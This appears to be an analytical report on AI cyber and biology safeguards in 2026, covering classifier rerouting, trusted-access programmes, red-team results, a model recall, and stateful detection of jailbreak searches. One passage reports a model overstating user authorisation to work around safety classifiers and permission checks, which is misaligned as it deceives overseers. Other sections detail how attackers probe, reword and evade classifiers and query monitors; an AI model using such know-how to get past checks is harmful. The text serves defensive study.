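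In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer reports that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer checked their logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model. They say the rerouting later came back even though they had verified their identity.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers could flag legitimate security work and even activity unrelated to security. It acknowledged too that it was making decisions about whole accounts, so a flagged user had to join a verification programme to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out.

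We can't tell from these statements how many people were affected. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that was a forecast, not a count of errors, and a few angry posts can't show how common the problem was. Some users blamed a bug that OpenAI had since fixed, but OpenAI didn't mention one in its explanation of the safeguards. OpenAI's own account does establish that it launched the rerouting before its classifiers were well calibrated and before most users could see it happen.

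### Deciding about a request or about an account

OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases". The case for doing so is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a programmer sends 1,400 requests a week and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000. A security tester sends just as many, but the classifier wrongly flags one in 20 because the work looks like an attack. If false flags occur independently, different rules would have these effects in a week:

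| Rule | Programmer | Security tester |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute only flagged requests | 1.4 requests on average | 70 requests on average |
| Reroute the account after one flag | 75% chance of losing access | Almost certain to lose access |
| Reroute the account after five flags | 1.4% chance of losing access | Almost certain to lose access |

If a single flag moved a user to a weaker model, most innocent programmers would be moved, even though the classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of their requests. Requiring five flags would protect them but not the tester, whose harmless requests keep setting off the classifier. Rerouting only the flagged requests would let the tester use the stronger model for 95% of the work, though the other 5% may be the part that needs it.

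The drawback is that each request then shows an attacker which side of the boundary it fell on, because the log names the model that responded. Under an account-level rule that acts on the fifth flag, an attacker who loses access after 100 varied requests can infer that the last one was flagged, but not which four of the previous 99 were. There are almost 3.8 million possible combinations. If OpenAI waits before acting, the attacker can't be sure that even the last request was flagged. The attacker also needs another account to continue.

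OpenAI has at times invited users to reword flagged requests. The notice that GPT-5.5 users could see in May 2026, reproduced in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), read, "If this seems wrong, try rephrasing your request." This is reasonable advice for honest users, but someone attacking the classifier would also rephrase a request until it passes.

In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a Codex user complains that OpenAI's warning didn't identify the activity behind it. A warning this vague keeps a guilty customer from learning which request was flagged, but it also keeps an innocent one from correcting a mistake or changing their behaviour.

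Request-level checks have a security advantage because they can stop the first dangerous answer. A rule that waits for five flags may let four harmful requests through, and an attacker may need only one. But each request in a harmful series may look harmless by itself. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into an attack.

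OpenAI uses both request-level and account-level controls. Codex now runs additional checks on individual requests, and for accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests and the monitors read more context. This makes probing harder, because the boundary an attacker has mapped may move once the account looks suspicious. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for work that can be either defensive or malicious.

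A suspension from OpenAI's API can temporarily cut off a customer's entire organisation, according to OpenAI. A business that attaches a separate identifier to each of its users can limit the suspension to the person responsible, after warnings and human review. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain, probably because it can't review their earlier conversations. Anyone suspended can appeal to have access restored before the seven days end.

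### Trusted Access for Cyber

Neither kind of check can determine a user's intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same request could come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Trusted Access gives people more freedom if they show who they are and, for organisations, what work they do.

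Bayes' rule shows why identity can help where content can't. For a request $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{malicious})}{P(x\mid \text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

The last fraction is the ratio of malicious to honest users before anyone reads the request. Suppose the general public includes one malicious user for every 1,000 honest ones, and malicious users are 50 times as likely to ask for a working exploit. Then the people who ask for one include one malicious user for every 20 honest ones. Among verified security professionals, there might be one malicious user for every 10,000 honest ones. The request is also weaker evidence of malice in this group, because honest professionals often ask for exploits to test their own systems. If malicious professionals are only twice as likely to ask, those who ask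 include one malicious user for every 5,000 honest ones. The operator could reasonably refuse a request from the public and grant the same request from a verified professional.

The programme has tightened its account requirements as it has expanded access. In February, individuals only had to verify their identity. One user in the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* describes showing government ID and recording a selfie video. By November, according to OpenAI, individuals also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. The required security settings disable passwords, text-message codes and ordinary account recovery by email. Existing individual members had until 1 October to comply or lose access.

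In return, members get fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting refusals from all the leading AI models. In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less.

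These two layers blocked different requests. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the guardrails on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The system-level guardrails had blocked most requests for simpler demonstrations that a flaw can be exploited. Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on these from 5% to 90%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4% to 92%.

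Those last figures also show how useful a stolen account could be. An attacker who takes over an account with reduced safeguards doesn't need to find the classifier's boundary, because the account's owner already has permission to cross much of it. A physical key makes it much harder to sign in with a stolen password, but it does less against malware on a computer where the owner is already signed in, and nothing against a colleague who shares the organisation's access. OpenAI includes "compromised trusted identities" in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra.

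Dishonest members are even harder to guard against. An identity check can confirm who someone is, but not what they plan to do. It may deter people who fear prosecution, since OpenAI would know whom to report, but someone beyond the reach of the law or using a willing accomplice's identity has less to fear.

OpenAI also has limited ability to check whether a member may attack a particular target. Members must agree to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but a model can't verify ownership or permission from a web address alone. Trusted Access doesn't set the scope of a customer's work. OpenAI tells developers to check each proposed action against the authorised scope before their agents carry it out, and to block the action if no check is available.

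### The programme in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, the newest models required more trust than older ones. This is how OpenAI described access for approved members:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
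| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

After approval, an administrator or user must still switch on the reduced safeguards, which are off by default in the Codex app. Members can't use them in products for their own customers, so one approved company can't give thousands of unapproved people access. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates at its highest level of cyber capability, also accepts API requests only from an approved list of internet addresses, so a stolen access key is of little use from anywhere else.

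Individuals can apply for Blue but, with a few exceptions, not for Red. An independent security researcher who has passed every check therefore still faces the same standard classifiers on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has passed none. The researcher can get fewer refusals by switching to GPT-6 Sol or another older model, but those models are less capable.

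## Claude Fable 5: one classifier between the public and a restricted capability

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single AI model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. The two have the same weights, so Fable 5 also has any skill that made Mythos 5 too risky for general release. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to keep the public from using those skills. When the classifiers flag a request, an older model can answer it instead. OpenAI had set up a similar arrangement for its coding model in February.

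Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both models because of a report that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic took the models offline, and Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July.

### What the classifiers hold back

Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). How much the classifiers protect therefore depends on how much more Mythos 5 can do than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models includes these cybersecurity results, with Mythos 5's safeguards switched off:

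| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and use it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Turn known Firefox flaws into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models are almost equally good at reproducing a flaw from a description. But Mythos 5 was ten times as likely to produce a working exploit in the Firefox test, which left out some of the browser's defences. The classifiers matter most for exploit writing.

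Anthropic kept its existing classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and added new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. Distillation, a form of model extraction, means training another model on Claude's answers. The cyber safeguards use the same two-stage design as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, with a probe in front of a language-model classifier.

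In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes automatically to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. The main API by default blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can then resend the request to another model, or opt in to have Anthropic do it, in which case the response records the switch. Some other interfaces switch models for flagged requests automatically, and developers can't turn this off.

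In each case, the sender can tell a classifier's decision from a refusal the model writes. Researchers have found that layered pipelines are weaker when attackers can target the layers one at a time.

An attacker who triggers the classifiers gets at most an answer from Opus 4.8, a model they could have queried directly. If a request gets past the classifiers, it reaches the full model, and only that model's training to refuse can prevent an immediate answer.

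Anthropic measured how often the classifiers would trigger by running Fable 5 on a benchmark whose task is to attack Chrome's JavaScript engine over as many as 300 turns. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. The benchmark's requests are undisguised, so this is weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform against a determined attacker. The delay matters because the classifiers have far fewer chances to catch a single question than a long attack.

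### How testers attacked it before launch

Anthropic prepared realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure to complete one would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. It expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect.

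Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself. Others attacked a stand-in, which was Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
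| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly the stand-in | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |

None of them found a universal jailbreak that worked on complete attack tasks. Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, couldn't get the model to complete any of their tasks, although 10a Labs spent only about 20 hours on one ransomware task. Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful questions, and none got the model to help.

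The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose team needed only hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The team couldn't reliably get the model through a complete attack in the time available, but was already changing its method to try. The institute cautions that these were interim results from a short, new kind of test, so the times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models. Testing was still under way when Anthropic launched the model.

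The private bounty provides very little reassurance. People broke the stand-in twice in about 100,000 attempts. If Fable 5 were equally easy to break, the expected number of successes in 2,000 submissions would be 0.04, and the chance of seeing none would be about 96%. Such a brief test of the real model could reveal only a very large weakness.

Participants in both bounties also couldn't run highly automated attacks, because they had no API access, and couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. A real attacker could do both, as could Anthropic's automated attacker, which could also split a task into smaller pieces. Anthropic's attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable 5.

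That is a large drop, but older models could do all the tasks, and Opus 4.8 would have been a much easier way to get one done. The test measures how well the classifiers block requests, but it doesn't directly measure how much harm the remaining 5% could do. Anthropic considers these tasks too simple to indicate a significant weakness.

### The recall

The report that alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

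On Friday 12 June, the government placed both models under export controls, effective immediately. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic is an interested party and describes the government's reasons only briefly, but worry among officials would have been understandable. Anthropic had justified the public release by arguing that its safeguards kept the most dangerous cyber skills out of reach. Within days, another company had got the model to do work those safeguards were supposed to block. Nobody could know immediately whether the same method would unlock more dangerous skills. If it did, each day of delay would have given hostile governments and criminals more time to discover the method too.

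Anthropic replied that the researchers hadn't obtained anything special. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. An attacker without Fable 5 could therefore still have done all of this.

This is a good answer to the question of how much harm the reported outputs could do, and it fits the benchmark results, in which Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws. It is a weaker answer to what else the technique could have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos-level models, but doesn't describe how hard anyone tried to extend it. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it prompted the weaker models, which matters because a model can find a flaw more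 easily if it is told roughly where to look.

Some outside observers were sceptical of the government's reaction. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary, questions whether concerns about Fable 5's cyber skills were justified and suggests that Amazon's example showed too little knowledge of what AI models could already do. The UK institute's findings support part of this criticism. Anthropic had published them on launch day, so it was already public that skilled testers could get answers to individual cyber questions.

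Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported behaviour and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

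The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would handle a new variation. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so by Anthropic's own reasoning, it was blocking more legitimate work to prevent something that weaker models would do anyway. Its clearest benefit was probably helping to end the dispute.

For customers, the classifiers were a different kind of single point of failure. Because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, they lost access to the model for all their work, most of which had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

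### Why the safeguards block harmless requests on purpose

Amazon's technique got the model to do something that Anthropic blocks but doesn't consider very dangerous. The classifiers block such behavior as a deliberate safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
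|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

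The safety margin consists of the blocked requests in the last two rows. It gives the classifiers room for error, because they may still block a request that a jailbreak has made look somewhat safer.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and real danger starts at 70. An operator could set the threshold at 65, for a small margin, or at 40, for a large one. An attacker then finds a writing style that lowers every score by 20.

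| Request | Normal score | Score with the jailbreak | Threshold of 65 | Threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a simple flaw | 50 | 30 | Passed all along | Now passes |
| Write a working exploit | 75 | 55 | Now passes | Still blocked |
| Write ransomware | 95 | 75 | Still blocked | Still blocked |

The jailbreak gets something past the classifier in both cases, but when the margin is small the attacker gains a working exploit, and when it is large the attacker gains only help that isn't very dangerous.

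Anthropic calls the second outcome a minor jailbreak, and on 30 June it put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually rates this kind as low to moderate severity because the attacker can't do much else with it. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 then.

Real jailbreaks don't lower every score equally. A disguise that suits one dangerous task could lower that task's score by 60 points and leave the others unchanged, and a margin of 30 points wouldn't stop it. A minor jailbreak can also help an attacker by showing which kind of disguise is worth developing.

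A large margin also has a political drawback. It makes harmless bypasses more common, because much of what the classifiers block is harmless. Someone who gets past them can truthfully say they broke the safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the bypass gave access to anything dangerous. Anthropic and the government took more than two weeks to settle that question about Amazon's report.

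### A scale for how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic responded by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The level depends on four scores, which the assessor adds up:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
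- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

Assessors can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the lowest level, however broad or easy it is. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report would get that rating.

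Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it doesn't measure the total danger. If all the widely available models get better at writing exploits, the baseline rises, and a jailbreak that would once have been serious drops to CJS-0 even though attackers are now better equipped. The score also depends on which other models the assessor tries and how thoroughly they test them. A developer rating jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to find a weaker model that can do the same, so the comparison would be more credible if someone else made it.

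### The cost in false positives

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn conceding that "there might be some benign requests that end up being blocked initially".

Switches occurred in an average of 5% of sessions, but they must have been concentrated among people in certain fields. Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could hardly have avoided the switches that a novelist might never have seen. If every session had instead had the same 5% chance, a person with 20 sessions a month would have had a 64% chance of at least one switch.

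Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company's first classifier was so broad. Harmless and harmful biology can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model with a crude one and refined it afterwards.

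The refined classifier arrived on 7 August and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained it. Fable 5 could then help far more people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

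If the new classifier catches all the dual-use requests that the old one did, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic had no particular reason to block. But Anthropic says only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, and doesn't publish a miss rate. Retraining can reduce false positives without increasing misses, but raising a threshold can't. Without a miss rate, we can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from missing more harmful or dual-use requests.

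The classifier also affected programmers. After Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company soon showed that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post also reports that cyber safeguards made the next version, Fable 5.1, score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a programming test, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

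The size of such a loss is the share of tasks that fall back, multiplied by the difference between the two models on those tasks. If a quarter of tasks go to a model that solves 70% of them instead of 90%, the overall score falls by

$$0.25\times(90-70)=5$$

points. Fallback is therefore cheap when the weaker model is nearly as good, and expensive on the difficult work for which customers chose the stronger one.

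Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it was never realistic to expect a public version of Mythos 5 without these safeguards. Without Fable 5, people would have used Opus 4.8 for everything, so being sent back to it about 5% of the time is still an improvement. This is persuasive for someone whose work rarely triggers the classifiers, but less so for a biologist, who in June would have been getting Opus 4.8 for most questions with or without Fable 5.

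### Should a safeguard be visible?

Users could see when Fable 5 handed a cyber or biology question to another model, but the original safeguard against frontier AI development would have been hidden from them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's plan to "limit Claude's effectiveness" for work such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing chips for them. According to Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would have altered the request or steered the model's internal processing in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user. The user would have received a worse answer that still appeared to come from Fable 5 at full strength.

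Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were also the most willing to ignore those terms. Critics could reasonably suspect a commercial motive too, since the safeguard would hold back Anthropic's rivals.

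Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic apologised. By 11 June, two days after the launch, it had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model, the same response it used for other flagged requests. It also warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around.

The warning is correct in principle, because an attacker who can't see the switch has to judge from the quality of the answer whether the safeguard was active. If they judge wrongly a quarter of the time and their mistakes are independent, they would have to repeat each test 19 times and take the majority result to be 99% sure, by the same arithmetic used for noisy image classifiers.

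That is a substantial obstacle for a casual attacker, but this safeguard was aimed at AI developers, who are unusually well placed to overcome it. They can run the code that Fable 5 writes and measure its performance. They can also give the same task to other models, or mix in tasks with known answers. Each comparison makes their judgement more accurate, so they need fewer repeats.

Unlike a visible safeguard, a hidden one can waste a rival's time by letting them build on poor work. It would do the same to an honest researcher whom the classifier flags by mistake. If the switch were visible, that researcher could at least rephrase the question or use a different model.

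The safeguard also harms people whose answers it never spoils. Suppose it spoils one in every 100 answers given to a group of machine-learning researchers, and Fable 5 gives another ten bad answers through ordinary mistakes. There is then a 1 in 11 chance that Anthropic caused a given bad answer on purpose. The researchers can't check, so they come to suspect all eleven bad answers and some good ones.

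A hidden safeguard would have been an even bigger problem for evaluators. Safety researchers want to know how much AI models can speed up AI development, and it would have lowered the model's performance on just this kind of work. Anthropic can give chosen evaluators a version without the safeguard, but anyone testing the public model independently would have got a score that was too low, with no way to correct it. When the switch is visible, independent testers can count the fallbacks and report the affected tasks separately.

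The tests before launch also suggest that a good classifier doesn't need this kind of secrecy. Bug bounty participants could see when they were blocked, and they still found only two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts at the stand-in. Nobody ran the same contest with hidden blocks, so we don't know how much secrecy would have added. But an operator can discourage probing in other ways, such as charging for some refusals or suspending accounts, without passing off a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best effort.

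### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has kept the same basic arrangement in later versions but changed what the classifiers block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, says that the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. The public can therefore openly ask for much of what Amazon's researchers needed a special technique to get in June. Fable 5.1's classifiers are otherwise meant to block the same risky requests as before.

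Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. Anthropic still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, which suggests that the classifiers had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but "critical" is only the top level of its scale, so there may have been serious jailbreaks below that level.

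According to the same document, Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Apparently, a capable agent can work around a classifier even when its user isn't trying to evade anything.

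The current version, Fable 5.2, appeared on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it again has the same underlying model as the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, but with strong cyber and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes the more permissive safeguards on Mythos 5.2 as the only difference between them.

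In June, only a small group of partners could use Mythos. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply through two verification programmes, so more of the professionals whom the classifiers used to block have a legitimate way to avoid them. Everyone else still uses the model through the classifiers, and with each release a successful jailbreak gives access to a more capable model.

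## Monitoring accounts and traffic behind the classifier

Most of the classifiers described so far evaluate each exchange separately, so someone can try thousands of wordings without the earlier attempts affecting how later ones are classified. But a search like this produces a series of similar queries, many of them flagged, often from the same few accounts. Looking for this pattern is called stateful detection. It can stop a search before it succeeds, even if the classifier still has weaknesses to find.

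### Recognising a search from its queries

Researchers first tried this kind of monitoring on image classifiers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) detected attacks such as the Boundary Attack by looking for long runs of almost identical pictures. These attacks produce such runs because they move in small steps, and honest users rarely do.

Their detector keeps a history of each user's queries, but it doesn't store the pictures themselves. A small neural network converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on shifted, rotated and brightened copies, so that it gives similar lists to pictures that look alike. For each new query $x$, the detector finds the $k$ most similar queries in the user's history and computes their average distance from it:

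$$\bar d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert$$

Here $E(x)$ is the list of numbers for the new picture, and $E(x_i)$ is the list for one of the earlier ones. If the average distance is below a threshold, the detector flags an attack, and the operator can close the account. Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order.

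The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and set off the detector 288 times. Another attack, NES, used 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible with this detector, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its history after each detection. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, altering a single picture with the Boundary Attack takes nearly 300 accounts.

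An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the queries look less alike. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the brightness or angle of each picture before sending it, and by training a neural network to make the pictures look as different as possible without changing their labels. Of the methods they tried, the neural network worked best at helping NES avoid detection. It reduced the number of detections to 97, but the attack then succeeded only 76% of the time. Against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, the same attack caused 12 detections.

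The attacker could also try to avoid detection completely. If the detector deletes each query after 100 hours, the attacker can pause whenever the next query would trigger a detection. With 97 pauses, the attack takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the detector instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send harmless pictures until they replace the old queries. That takes about 970,000 queries, which would have cost around $1,500 at Google's prices in 2019, compared with about $20 without the detector. These estimates favor the attacker because they assume the attacker knows when a detection is coming, which normally wouldn't be true.

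### Comparing queries across accounts

Closing accounts works only if new ones are hard to get. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Blacklight* that an attacker can always get another account. They found that the earlier detector flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, because it cleared its history after each detection. Attackers who switched accounts and continued succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

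Blacklight compares each query with recent queries from every account. It makes a compact fingerprint of each picture in four steps:

1. Round the brightness values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the picture and compute a hash of the values inside it at each position, using a secret number that outsiders don't know.
3. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
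4. Flag the picture if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any stored fingerprint.

A small colour picture has 3,072 brightness values, which give 3,053 hashes with a window of 20 values. Changing one value alters at most 20 of those hashes, so on average fewer than one of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint will change. An attacker can't work out which changes would affect the fingerprint most, because that depends on the secret number.

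The table shows how Blacklight performed on photographs. Li and colleagues measured the length of each attack without the defence.

| Attack | Typical queries to succeed | Average queries before detection | Share of attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| ECO, using scores | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |

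Blacklight detected every attack across all four image datasets. It usually needed 2 to 7 queries to do so, or 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack, and it flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images.

Blacklight rejects flagged queries but leaves the account open, so a false positive blocks only one of an honest user's pictures. Rejecting queries was enough to stop every attack from succeeding within 100,000 queries, because the attacker got almost no useful answers. An attacker who waited after each rejection for the fingerprints to reset the next day would have needed about three years, even with the fastest attack.

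Later attacks designed to avoid these detectors got past several of them, including Blacklight, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). That paper proposes a detector that also looks for patterns in the classifier's answers over time, since an attacker's search leaves traces there.

Similar queries are weaker evidence of an attack when they are text than when they are images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that even harmless images can be unexpectedly similar, and harmless text queries often are. A business may run thousands of invoices through the same prompt, and a coding agent may resend a whole conversation each time it adds a line. An operator can look for similar requests that the classifier also flags unusually often, which shouldn't happen with the invoices.

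Blacklight also relies on the altered picture staying close to the original, a limit that doesn't apply to someone rewording a request to an AI system. When Li and colleagues let attackers make changes four times as large, Blacklight's detection rate for the HopSkipJump attack on small pictures fell from 100% to 40%.

### A search against two AI companies

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated attack using only flagged-or-not answers got past classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. It took about 660,000 queries, costing roughly $330, to get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries, costing roughly $210, to get past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both attacks ran on accounts that were exempt from bans.

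Because of the exemption, the test measured the classifiers without one of the defences that normally protect them. AISI says that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. The test does show that price is no obstacle, since each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less.

AISI doubts that companies can solve the problem just by improving classifiers that look at one interaction at a time. It recommends "batch-level monitoring", which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It also recommends layered defences without a single point of failure, especially one that an attacker can optimise against directly.

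AISI told both companies before publishing. Each developed measures against this attack, and both are still working with the institute to test their defences. AISI doesn't describe the measures or say how well they work, so we can't tell how much harder the attack has become.

The attack also took a lot of skill. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. That difficulty may have kept most criminals from copying the attack in early 2026, but it is a poor long-term defence. By October, Anthropic's automated red-teaming system was finding jailbreaks in a day or two.

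### How many accounts a search needs

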